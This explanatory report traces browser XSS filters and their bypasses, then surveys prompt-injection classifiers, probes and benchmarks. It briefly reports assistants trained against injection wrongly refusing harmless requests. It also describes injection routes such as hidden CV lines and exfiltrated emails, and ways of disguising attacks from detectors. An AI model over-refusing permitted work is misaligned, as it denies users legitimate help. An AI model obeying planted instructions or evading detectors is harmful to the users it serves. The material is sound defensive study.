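| Assumption | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Every injected script passes through the HTML parser. | A page's own code can give text directly to the JavaScript engine. |
| The script is in the latest request. | A page can save text in the browser and use it after a later request. |
| The script is in the web address or the submitted form data. | A page can also read text from other places, such as messages sent by another window. |
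| An attack needs a quotation mark or an angle bracket. | Some carelessly written pages are open to attacks without either. |
| The attacker injects a complete tag, attribute or script. | The attacker may only need to add text to one that the page already contains. |
| The injected text arrives in one piece. | A page may combine two inputs and put its own text between them. |
| The site leaves the text unchanged. | A change to a single character can prevent a match. |

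The Auditor compared the page only with the latest request and kept no record of earlier ones, so it missed payloads saved in the victim's own browser for much the same reason that it would miss stored XSS. For example, a site might save a visitor's preferred language in the browser on Monday and write it into the page on Friday. If an attacker supplied the saved text, Friday's request would contain no trace of it.

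Some of the gaps came from attempts to speed up the filter. The Auditor once checked markup that a page's scripts added after loading, but Google dropped this check because it slowed pages that added a lot of markup. The Auditor also ran its checks only if the request contained a quotation mark or an angle bracket.

Stock and colleagues thought Google might be able to extend the Auditor to more parts of the browser, but that the weakness of text matching would be very difficult, if not impossible, to remove. They found 13 bypasses of the matching alone, although many other people had been looking for faults in the filter. One problem was that when the page's own text directly followed the attacker's, the resulting script matched nothing in the request. Bates and colleagues had recognised this problem in 2010 and proposed comparing only a script's first seven characters, but Chrome 4 did not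 include that measure. By 2014 the Auditor had other defences against the problem, and Stock and colleagues found four ways around them.

These results cast doubt on the earlier hope that every false negative would turn out to be a programming mistake. But the 73% figure applies to DOM-based XSS, not to reflected XSS. Stock and colleagues suspected that the faults in text matching would also allow some reflected attacks, but they left that question to later work.

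### Attacks that contained no script

Three years later, Lekies, Kotowicz and colleagues (2017) bypassed the Auditor by injecting markup that contained no script it would recognise. Many sites by then used JavaScript frameworks, libraries of ready-made code for building pages. *Code-Reuse Attacks for the Web* showed that a framework's own code could turn harmless-looking markup into a working script. The researchers called the pieces of code that did this "script gadgets".

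Suppose the recipe site uses a framework that shows a small pop-up label when the user points at an ingredient. The framework reads the label's text from an attribute and writes it into the page as markup. An attacker who can inject markup adds a label whose text contains a script. When the Auditor checks the page, the script is only text in an attribute, so the Auditor leaves it alone. The framework then writes the text into the page, and the browser runs the script.

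The researchers examined 16 popular frameworks and libraries and bypassed the Auditor in 13 of them. They bypassed Edge's filter and NoScript, a browser add-on, in nine each. The Auditor checked only code that was about to run, which had kept its false positives low. It did worst here because the site's own trusted code ran the attacker's script.

The figure of 13 out of 16 counts frameworks with at least one bypass, so it does not measure the share of websites that were exposed or the share of attacks that would get through. In *Breaking XSS mitigations via Script Gadgets*, Lekies, Kotowicz and Vela Nava (2017) report that some of the bypasses needed particular code on the site itself, and that one framework had gadgets only in a version for developers. They also caution that they compared the defences only on this weakness, and did not consider their cost or how well they stopped ordinary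 XSS.

The researchers crawled the 5,000 most popular websites to measure how common gadgets were. Their software confirmed working gadgets on 19.88% of the domains. They regard this as a lower bound because the software counted only gadgets it could exploit automatically.

A filter could in principle recognise the markup that each framework treats specially. Lekies and colleagues expected this to be difficult because there are many frameworks, and to cause false positives because the same markup has legitimate uses. Changing the frameworks would also be hard, because their developers could argue that a gadget is not a bug, or is even a useful feature, and that the fault lies with the site that lets an attacker inject markup.

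### Neutralising scripts or blocking pages

When the Auditor found a match, it could disable the matching script or block the whole page. Google tried each response as the default, and attackers found ways to exploit both.

At first, the Auditor's default was to disable any script it flagged, so attackers could trigger false positives to disable a page's own scripts, as they could in Internet Explorer. Bates and colleagues knew in 2010 that attackers could do this to scripts that stop other sites from framing a page. They considered the risk acceptable because attackers could already defeat many of those scripts in other ways, and they let sites choose to block the entire page instead.

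Six years later, Chrome engineer Mike West proposed in *Intent to Ship* (2016) that blocking become the default. He argued that an unsuspecting site could not guard against an attacker who disabled selected scripts. Google already used the blocking setting on almost all its own sites. His colleague Artur Janc added that Google had had XSS flaws specific to Internet Explorer in a few places where it had forgotten to turn that setting on.

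The main objection was that false positives would do more damage, because a page that would previously have lost one script would now fail to load at all. West reported that the Auditor had disabled scripts 2,617 times in a week on Chrome's developer channel, or about three or seven times per million page views, depending on the measure. He remembered no reports of false positives and said that people mostly complained that the Auditor didn't catch enough.

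The low count reassured his colleagues that few pages would break, but it is weak evidence of how much protection the Auditor gave, because Chrome could not identify which of the 2,617 cases were attacks. Google adopted the change, and blocking became the default in Chrome 57.

Blocking protected a page's scripts but could reveal the page's contents, because another site could load the page in a frame and use blocks to test guesses about its scripts. For example, if a shop's page contained one script for members and another for guests, the other site could test for the members' script to learn whether the visitor had an account.

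Chrome's engineers tried to prevent a site from detecting whether the Auditor had blocked a page in a frame. They blocked most of the known detection methods, but new ones appeared. In November 2018, according to the security researcher Frederik Braun, a site could recognise a Chrome error page in a frame because the browser signalled the error twice. The Auditor could also report detections to site owners, and Launchpad's *CVE 2017-5069* describes a flaw in those reports that let a malicious page get around Chrome's checks on requests between sites.

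In April 2019, with Chrome 74, Google returned to disabling scripts. A researcher known as terjanq soon demonstrated the old problem in a hacking competition. The Daily Swig's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security* explains that the competition's site checked untrusted content with a script that depended on a second script. Terjanq made the Auditor disable the second script, so the check failed and the browser ran a script that he had injected.

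Terjanq said researchers had known of the technique for years, and he considered it more dangerous than the leaks that blocking had caused. The change had not closed all of those leaks either. He wanted browsers to turn such filters off by default and let each site decide whether to use one. Facebook had already turned the Auditor off for its pages and, by his account, Google had recently done the same for its web services.

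### The case for removing it

Some members of Google's security team wanted to remove the Auditor as early as 2016. West mentioned their view in his proposal and disagreed with it, without listing his reasons. The team later formally suggested retiring the Auditor, but Chrome's security team dismissed the suggestion, as Braun reported in May 2019.

In a statement quoted in Naked Security's *Google Chrome is ditching its XSS detection tool*, Vela Nava, by then a senior security engineer at Google, wrote that his team had found no evidence that the Auditor stopped any XSS. Over three months, they had examined every XSS bug in Google's own systems that triggered the Auditor and found a bypass for each one.

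This survey comes closer than the earlier studies to testing the Auditor on its intended task, because it began with flaws where the filter had detected an attack. It shows that a skilled person could bypass the filter, but not how often attackers tried or how many gave up when their first attempt failed. Vela Nava's statement does not include the number of bugs, and the people looking for bypasses were specialists who knew the filter well.

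He also argued that the Auditor gave developers false assurance. His team had trouble explaining to them why they should fix a flaw when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. Suppose a tester sends the recipe site's owner a link that exploits the search page. The owner opens it in Chrome, sees that the script does not run, and gives the repair low priority. Firefox users have no filter, and Chrome users remain exposed to anyone who knows a bypass. Without the filter, the owner would see the attack work and might fix the page that day.

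Bates and colleagues proposed the filter partly to protect users while sites were slow to repair their flaws, but under this argument the protection could make the repairs slower. The evidence is the experience of one company's security team, and Vela Nava did not say how many repairs the Auditor had delayed. The argument is also weaker for neglected sites whose owners would never have made the repairs. A filter that stopped some attacks could only help their visitors, provided it did not introduce other weaknesses.

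### The case for keeping it

The post *Why Was the XSSAudit Feature Removed in Chrome?* (2019) defended the Auditor from a security practitioner's point of view. It argued that attackers found the filter a troublesome obstacle and could bypass it only in very unusual circumstances. The main alternative, Content Security Policy, gave site owners a lot of extra work and was also imperfect. According to the post, the Auditor was useful to nearly everyone except browser makers, who had to maintain it.

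The claim that bypasses were rare is hard to reconcile with Google's survey and the earlier studies. But the post's point about effort is reasonable. The Auditor required none from site owners, so it could help visitors to sites that would never adopt a better defence. Terjanq, who wanted the Auditor off by default, also wrote that its blocking mode had been a great protector of vulnerable websites.

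The Auditor exposed information from sites that had no XSS flaw and so gained nothing from the filter. This harm weakens the post's defence of the Auditor, which assumes that Google removed it only because attackers could bypass it.

### Removal from Chrome and WebKit

Google announced the removal on 15 July 2019. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons:

- Bypasses were plentiful.
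- The Auditor prevented some legitimate sites from working.
- There was no good way to respond to a detection.
- The Auditor leaked information between sites.
- The leaks had proved difficult to fix.

The third reason, which sums up the changes of default, is that even a correct detection left Chrome with two responses, and an attacker could deliberately provoke either one on a page with no injected script. Lawrence explained in the same discussion that a match between a request and a page could be a real attack, a coincidence, or a false positive that someone had constructed to learn what the page contained, and the Auditor could not tell which.

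Bypasses persisted partly because Chromium classed them as functional issues rather than security bugs. Bates and colleagues had expected Google to fix them through automatic updates. PortSwigger's *The age of browser XSS filters is over* mentions a bypass by the researcher Mario Heiderich that still worked when Google announced the Auditor's removal.

West, who had opposed removal in 2016, now approved it, citing the leaks. He wrote, "I wish we could have made this work." Google disabled the Auditor permanently on 5 August 2019 and deleted it from Chrome 78. Medley told web developers in *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 78* that the Auditor could leak information between sites and that ways to bypass it were widely known.

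WebKit, for which Bates and colleagues had first written the Auditor, kept it for another two years. In September 2021, Fulgham announced in *Intent to Remove* (2021) that WebKit would remove it in the coming weeks. He called it "a great idea in its day" but judged that the work of maintaining it now far outweighed its small, perhaps nonexistent, benefit.

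## What replaced XSS filters on the web

By the time browsers dropped their filters, developers had other defences that stop outsiders' text from becoming code without having to detect whether it is malicious. Unlike browser filters, most of these defences need work from the site's owner.

### Encoding text for its place in the page

The basic defence is output encoding. The site replaces each character that has a special meaning in markup with a code that makes the browser display the character. Suppose a reader of the recipe site posts this comment:

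`Use <b>cold</b> butter & stir`

If the site copies the comment unchanged, the browser shows "cold" in bold. If the site encodes it, the page contains this:

`Use &lt;b&gt;cold&lt;/b&gt; butter &amp; stir`

The browser then displays the comment exactly as the reader typed it, including the angle brackets. If the comment contains a script, visitors see its text and the script doesn't run, whether its author is an attacker or a programmer asking for help. The site makes the same replacements in every comment, so nobody has to judge the author's intent or set a threshold. This also works for stored comments, because the site can encode them whenever it displays them.

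The developer has to know where the text will appear, because that determines which characters to encode. *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (David Klein, Barber and colleagues, 2022) summarises OWASP's advice, which is to encode five characters in ordinary page text: the two angle brackets, the ampersand and both kinds of quotation mark. Inside an HTML attribute, the advice covers nearly all punctuation, and inside a script, almost everything except letters and digits. It is easy to make mistakes. For example, JavaScript's built-in function for encoding web addresses replaces double quotation marks but not single ones, so it can protect an attribute enclosed in double marks but leave one in single marks open to attack.

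### Tracking untrusted characters

Encoding fails if a developer forgets it in one place. Stock and colleagues, whose attacks bypassed Chrome's Auditor in 2014, built a version of Chromium that could stop DOM-based XSS even on pages with such omissions. They used taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows it through a program:

1. The browser marks every character that comes from a source an outsider can control, such as the web address or a message from another window.
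2. The marks stay with the characters when the page's scripts cut, join or alter the text.
3. When the browser parses JavaScript, marked characters may form only plain values, such as a number or a quoted string. If they would form anything else, such as a call to a function, the browser stops running that block of code.
4. When a page loads a script from another address, marked characters may not determine which site the script comes from, unless it is the page's own site.

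Suppose a script on the recipe site takes a visitor's name from the web address and puts it in a greeting. The name "Ana" is marked, but the greeting still works because the name is only a quoted string. If the marked text closed the quotation and started a command, the browser would refuse to run the command.

Unlike the Auditor's text matching, taint tracking records where each character came from, so an attacker can't evade it by splitting a script between two inputs or relying on the page to alter it. The modified browser stopped all the attacks that the researchers generated, including those that bypassed the Auditor. It also kept track of the origin of text that a page saved in the browser and used later, although the researchers did not build attacks to test this. That record is lost when text passes through the server, so the method cannot stop XSS from comments stored there.

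To measure false positives, the researchers visited the 10,000 most popular sites and followed links one level down from their home pages. They assumed that nobody was attacking them, so they counted every block as a false positive. The browser blocked something in 0.16% of the 9.3 million documents and on 1.83% of the domains, or 183 sites. On 90 of those sites, about half, the blocked code contained a flaw that the researchers could exploit. The browser had therefore blocked a real danger there, but visitors would still have lost a working feature.

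The rule had to be narrow to keep the number this low. If the browser had also refused marked characters anywhere in an HTML attribute, it would have caused problems on more than 46% of the sites, because pages often build links and image addresses from text that outsiders can influence. Some sites turn input into code on purpose. The researchers let these sites remove the marks, which made each site responsible for checking the text first.

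The modified browser was 7% slower on average in standard speed tests, and 17% slower when the researchers made it treat all text as marked. They conceded that this might be too slow for Chrome, but expected a better-optimised version to be practical. CaMeL, a later defence for AI agents, also tracks where data comes from.

### Content Security Policy

A site can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules about which scripts may run on a page. Originally, sites listed the addresses scripts could load from. A strict policy also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly into the page. If the recipe site fails to encode a comment containing an inline script, the browser still does not run the script.

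*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum et al., 2016) describes CSP as defence in depth, for cases where encoding or another main defence has failed. The study found 26,011 different policies across about 1.7 million hosts in Google's search index. An attacker could bypass 94.72% of these policies, and 99.34% of the hosts used a policy that gave no protection against XSS.

About nine in ten of the policies allowed inline scripts or scripts from any address, either of which removes the protection. Site owners had reason to allow inline scripts, because blocking them often meant rewriting their pages.

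The stricter policies had a less obvious weakness, and attackers could bypass about half of them too. A list of permitted addresses is useful only if everything at those addresses is safe. A large domain may host thousands of scripts, and an attacker needs just one that can be misused. Some servers return a script containing text chosen by whoever requests it, and some code libraries treat parts of the page as instructions, much like the script gadgets that defeated the Auditor. Of the 15 domains that policies most often permitted as sources of scripts, 14 hosted something unsafe. Allowlists are normally the safer kind of list, but these permitted whole domains when the site needed only particular scripts.

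Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google recommended replacing the lists with nonces. A nonce is a new random value that the server generates for each page load and puts in both the policy and the tags of the site's own scripts. The browser runs only scripts with the matching value. An attacker who posts a script in a comment cannot know the value that the server will generate when someone later loads the page.

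Many legitimate scripts load further scripts, which would not have the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed a setting called `strict-dynamic`, which also permits any script that a permitted script adds. This makes nonces easier to adopt but requires more trust in the site's own code, because if an attacker can make a permitted script add a malicious one, the browser will run that as well.

### Sanitisers that developers write themselves

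Sites that let people post bold text or links cannot encode everything, so they need a sanitiser that keeps some markup and removes the rest. Developers also write sanitisers for simpler jobs, such as cleaning a value taken from the web address before adding it to the page.

Klein and colleagues examined such sanitisers on the 20,000 most popular websites in the spring of 2021. They used a browser with taint tracking to record each change a page made to untrusted text, then calculated whether any input could come out as a working script. They judged 88 of the 705 sanitisers they analysed (12.5%) to be insecure where the site used them. They confirmed 40 of these by running a harmless test script. They could not test another ten, and the remaining 38 attempts failed, often because other code on the site interfered.

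The mistakes were of several kinds:

- Some developers listed a few dangerous tags and missed others that could also run scripts.
- Some removed forbidden text in a way that let the remaining pieces join up into something forbidden.
- Some used a JavaScript function that replaces only the first match, apparently expecting it to replace all of them.
- Some encoded the right characters for ordinary text, but then put the result in an attribute.
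- One sanitiser blocked the particular script that testers commonly use to demonstrate XSS, and little else.

Only 18.1% of the secure sanitisers used for attributes covered all the characters that OWASP recommends. The others might be safe where they were, but a developer could create a flaw by copying one to another page or changing the type of quotation mark around the attribute.

Klein and colleagues note that developers can avoid most of this trouble by encoding all the recommended characters without trying to interpret the markup. This is secure, but it can break some functions, such as links whose addresses the server can no longer process.

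### Why a sanitiser and a browser can disagree

A sanitiser that has to keep some markup can use a real HTML parser to interpret it. The DOMPurify library parses the text into a tree of elements, removes those it does not allow, and turns the tree back into text. The page then passes this text to the browser, which parses it again.

Braun explains in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* that HTML can change meaning when software parses it, writes it out and parses it again. Its meaning also depends on the surrounding element. For example, `<td>` makes a table cell in a table row, but a browser ignores it in an ordinary paragraph. Sanitisers typically parse text as if it stood alone in an empty page, but the site may then insert it somewhere else.

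In an attack called mutation XSS, an attacker exploits the difference between the two parses with markup that is harmless in the first and contains a script in the second. Klein and colleagues report that people regularly find new bypasses of DOMPurify, even though it is well maintained. Internet Explorer's filter had a similar mismatch with the browser.

### setHTML() and Trusted Types

Braun, who works on Firefox's security, helped design a sanitiser built into the browser. His first plan was a function that returned clean text, but developers could have put that text in the wrong place. The final version, `setHTML()`, parses the untrusted text once, for the element where the text will go. It then removes whatever is not allowed, inserts the resulting tree directly into the page and returns nothing.

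Developers can adjust which elements `setHTML()` keeps. But according to MDN's *Element*, a reference page for web developers, the method always removes scripts, frames and code attached to events such as clicks, even if the developer's settings allow them.

`setHTML()` protects only the insertion it performs. *setHTML() / Sanitizer explictly call out that re-parsing (mXSS) is still a danger* (2026), a request to improve MDN's documentation, warns against saving the cleaned markup from the page in a database and later displaying it without `setHTML()`. The browser would then parse the stored text again without sanitising it. A site that stores comments should therefore call `setHTML()` each time it displays one.

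Developers can still forget to use the sanitiser, and Trusted Types guards against this. Normally, several JavaScript functions accept any text and treat it as markup or code. When a site turns on Trusted Types, the browser makes these functions accept only special objects, which the site creates by passing text through functions its developers have approved. If a developer forgets this step, the browser raises an error instead of inserting the text. Reviewers can then concentrate on the approved functions instead of searching the whole site for unsafe insertions.

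Trusted Types does not check whether the approved functions work correctly. Klein and colleagues point out that a site could approve one of the faulty sanitisers from their study. `setHTML()` helps to reduce this risk, and Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* recommends using the two together. A strict policy can allow `setHTML()` and block the unsafe ways of inserting markup.

Browsers have only recently made this combination possible. Chromium's compatibility data list support for Trusted Types from Chrome 83, Safari 26 and Firefox 148. The latest versions of all the main browsers have supported it since February 2026, according to MDN's *Window*. Firefox 148 was also the first browser to ship the standardised `setHTML()`. By August 2026, web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* listed support in Chrome and Edge from version 146, but none in Safari. Sites with Safari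 users therefore still needed another sanitiser.

### Why XSS is still common

XSS ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it had the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that MITRE based the list on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities. Most are flaws in software products, so the ranking does not show what share of websites have XSS or whether removing the browser filters made any difference.

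XSS is less prominent among the flaws that attackers are known to use, ranking tenth when MITRE considered known exploitation alone. The 2025 list links it to seven flaws known to have been exploited, compared with 20 for a weakness that lets attackers run operating-system commands. Part of the gap may exist because some attacks are easier to notice than others. Still, SecurityBrief UK suggests that XSS may get too much attention compared with the weaknesses that attackers more often use to take over systems.

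Encoding has been available throughout this history, but it protects only the places where developers use it. A large site may insert outsiders' text in hundreds of places, and one omission is enough for an attack. Browser makers also avoid changes that would break old websites, so the unsafe functions still work unless a site turns them off. Owners who never fix their sites are unlikely to turn on Trusted Types.

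The newer defences have also taken a lot of work to adopt. Mozilla, which led the early work on CSP in 2009, says that too few sites adopted it because it required major changes to existing sites and continuous review by security experts. Mozilla expects `setHTML()` to spread more easily because developers can often replace an unsafe insertion with it and change little else.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, puts more of the blame on software makers. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes the agency's view that old, well-understood flaws survive because of organisational culture and slow adoption of secure design rather than technical difficulty. CISA was discussing software flaws in general, but the 2021 study of websites by Klein and colleagues gives this view some support. They found untrusted text reaching dangerous functions on 3,787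 domains. They found sanitisers on 1,415 of these, while the other 2,372 had flaws that an attacker could exploit directly. Missing protection was much more common than faulty protection. Yet an eighth of the sanitisers they analysed were insecure, so even developers who tried to prevent XSS needed better tools than browsers then provided.

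## Prompt-injection classifiers: how they work and how they score on fixed tests

An instruction in English has no special characters to encode, so makers of AI assistants often inspect text for attacks, as websites and browsers once did. A prompt-injection classifier learns its patterns from examples, whereas Microsoft's engineers wrote the patterns in Internet Explorer's filter by hand.

### The common recipe

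Most of these classifiers start as a small, general-purpose language model. Many developers use DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft models that analyse text rather than write it. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Developers collect texts and label each one harmless or malicious.
2. They fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on these examples until malicious texts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores.
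3. The application passes each new text to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is above a threshold, often 0.5, the application blocks the text, removes it from the assistant's input, or stops and asks a person.

Developers who follow this recipe can still disagree about what counts as an attack. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the documentation for a classifier released in 2025, calls a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The previous version also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Meta's definition may therefore treat a line in a CV that asks for a high ranking as harmless, because the line doesn't mention any earlier instructions.

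Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for English text only. The security company trained it on more than 20 public datasets and on attacks from research papers, security competitions and user feedback. The company advises against scanning system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) because the detector produces false positives on them.

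A third detector, PIGuard, came out of research on false positives. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that classifiers had learned to treat particular words as signs of an attack. Protect AI's detector, for example, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, because "ignore" is common in attacks. The paper's test, NotInject, has 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three such words. Protect AI's detector passed 57% of them, and Meta's first Prompt Guard passed less than 1%. So people can provoke false alarms deliberately, at least in research tests.

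To reduce this bias, Li and Liu first trained a classifier on about 77,000 texts, then ran it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot contain an injected instruction, so any token that the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using these tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The retrained classifier let through 87% of NotInject sentences, up from 64%, and caught 77% of attacks, up from 76%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the classifier under its present name in *PIGuard*.

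The same bias can appear when developers train the assistant itself to refuse injected instructions. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that adding one word typical of attacks to a harmless request increased wrongful refusals by up to 50%.

### Commercial services and large models as judges

Cloud companies sell detection as a service. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that customers choose how confident the filter must be before it flags a text. Google suggests starting with a medium setting for prompt injection, and requiring higher confidence for products such as Gemini Enterprise to avoid false positives. Customers can also have Model Armor log its detections without blocking anything, to estimate the number of false positives before they turn on blocking.

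Microsoft's Prompt Shields has one filter for attacks by users and another for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. Microsoft suggests that customers who have problems with false positives consider exempting trusted sources from document scanning. Internet Explorer's filter exempted requests from within the same site for a similar reason, and attackers exploited the exemption. Much of the mail in a company's own mailbox comes from outsiders, even though the mailbox may look like a trusted source. Microsoft (2025) presents Prompt Shields as one of several layers of defence.

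Developers can also ask a large language model to judge the text. They don't need to train it, and they can give it the user's request along with the suspect document. The main disadvantage is speed. In Li and Liu's tests, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate on average than their small classifier (86% against 83%), but took 7.9 seconds per text instead of 15 milliseconds. Because the judge is itself a language model, an injected instruction in the text may influence its verdict.

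### Reading the assistant's internal activations

A probe is a classifier that uses the assistant's own internal activations instead of reading the text separately. As a model processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The probe described in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) takes the hidden state *h* just before the model writes its first word and calculates

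*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant, both learned from examples. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute *h* anyway, so the probe adds very little work. But running the probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model over the internet normally don't have.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) write in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A tool is a function the assistant can call, for instance to search a mailbox. Kale and Vishwanath treat the probe as a fast first filter that sends suspicious outputs to a slower second check.

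Probes trained in the standard way scored 0.97 to 1.00 AUROC on six open models in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, messaging and travel applications. AUROC, the usual measure for probes, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A simple formula that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no information from inside the model, scored 0.91 to 0.98. Attacks in the usual test tend to arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer, so a probe can score well without recognising them.

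Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with the same moment in the same conversation without the attack. In applications included in the training data, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data cut the two rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes still flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had worked on the agent.

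On unfamiliar applications, the new probes still raised few false alarms. But at the default threshold, they flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probes flagged 95%.

A probe's results also depend on which activations it uses. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 80% accuracy in distinguishing attacks from harmless inputs at every layer of its main test model. Detectors on later layers were more robust when attackers disguised words by swapping letters for digits. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five methods and finds that some were better at detecting attacks that failed and others at detecting attacks that succeeded. Two detectors that both read a model's internals may therefore measure different things.

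### Where to place the filter

An employer can check for hidden instructions in a CV at three points: when the applicant uploads the file, when the AI assistant retrieves it, and before the assistant acts on what it has read.

At upload, the filter has the document and perhaps some information about the sender. There is no hurry, so the employer can use a slow judge or have a person check doubtful files. But nobody knows yet what an assistant will use the CV for. The result also becomes outdated. If the employer installs a better classifier in June, a CV accepted in March stays in the folder unless someone scans it again.

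When the assistant retrieves the CV, the filter can inspect the text as the model will receive it, together with the user's request and any files retrieved with it. It can also use the latest version of the classifier. Liu's study assumes a detector in this position, between the agent and its tools, and Prompt Shields can scan tool responses in the same way. The check has to be fast because a user is waiting, and the application repeats it every time it retrieves the file.

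A filter can compare what the assistant is about to do with what the user requested. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant is about to email the applicants' addresses to a stranger, the mismatch is suspicious even if the CV looked harmless. But this check won't catch a hidden line that only makes the assistant praise the applicant, because the user did ask for a summary.

Retrieval is the best place for the main check on stored payloads. A check there covers files saved before the employer had a filter, and it runs before the assistant reads the text. Websites likewise encode comments when they display them, because they don't know until then where the text will go. Scanning at upload is a useful addition, especially if it keeps a malicious file from reaching many assistants.

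### Results on fixed tests

Protect AI reports that its detector was 99.93% accurate on the evaluation data used during development and 95.25% accurate on 20,000 prompts from other datasets. On those prompts, the detector caught 99.74% of attacks, and 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that about half the prompts were attacks and that the detector flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. That rate would be a serious problem in a mailbox, where nearly all messages are harmless.

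Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks, up from 21.2% for the first version, while flagging 1% of harmless texts. This test used jailbreaks, in which users try to override a model's safety training, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector catches instructions hidden in documents. Meta has kept the test data private. Meta also tested the detector on AgentDojo, where it prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. The product pages for Model Armor and Prompt Shields give no detection or false-positive rates.

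Liu compared 15 detectors on the kind of text an agent receives from its tools. He obtained harmless text by running the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, without any attack or language model. He then placed attacks in the data and repeated the calls. Besides AgentDojo, he used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and programming questions. The first three columns give the share of attacks each detector caught with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default threshold.

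| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | not reported |

PIGuard scored best on BIPIA but caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Liu's explanation is that detectors work on text that resembles their training examples in form. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but it contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench only as short prompts. When those 53 attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of them, no better than the 56% it caught of attacks absent from its training data. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent tests, was trained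 on texts similar to an agent's inputs.

False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench as well. But a low false-alarm rate on ordinary prose did not guarantee a low rate on these benchmarks. Protect AI's detector flagged 1.2% of business emails but 67% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

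Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026, to test how well detectors handle misleading, disguised and unfamiliar text. They trained three detectors on the benchmark's data and compared them with four existing ones. Their best detector, based on DeBERTa, flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real.

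The same detector flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts chosen from public collections because they discussed subjects such as security or instructions to AI models. It also flagged 48% of 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. The simplest of the three detectors scored a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks at 0.85. Someone using an assistant for security work could therefore trigger frequent false alarms.

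Changing the threshold could not solve the problem, because many harmless prompts had very high scores. In one training run of the DeBERTa detector, 32% scored 0.9 or more. None of the three detectors had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the prompts from public collections.

Shire and Kim then retrained the DeBERTa detector with 419 additional harmless examples. Its false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. PIGuard's improvement on NotInject may have similar limits, since GPT-4o mini wrote both PIGuard's additional training sentences and the test sentences. Liu found that PIGuard flagged almost 30% of harmless tool outputs, which supports this suspicion.

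The benchmark includes 405 attacks disguised with digits in place of letters, look-alike characters from other alphabets, or invisible characters. The three detectors trained on the benchmark caught 97% to 99% of them, but their training data included the same kinds of disguise. Protect AI's detector caught 91%. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32%, not much less than the 37% it caught in the ordinary test, so the disguises explain little of its poor result. Meta's narrower definition of an attack probably explains much of the gap between that 37% and Meta's 97.5%.

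Unfamiliar subjects caused both missed attacks and false alarms. A detector based on DistilBERT, another small language model, caught over 99% of attacks written in medical language but 44% of those written in programming terms. It also wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, although this rate varied widely between training runs. Unfamiliar formats caused even more false alarms. The researchers took harmless prompts that already resembled attacks and wrapped them in a data format, surrounded them with other text, or gave them an official-looking opening. The DeBERTa detector flagged 81% of the results, Protect AI's flagged 45%, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 33%. These tests were meant to provoke mistakes, so they do not predict the detectors' error rates on an ordinary company's documents.

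### False alarms among a million documents

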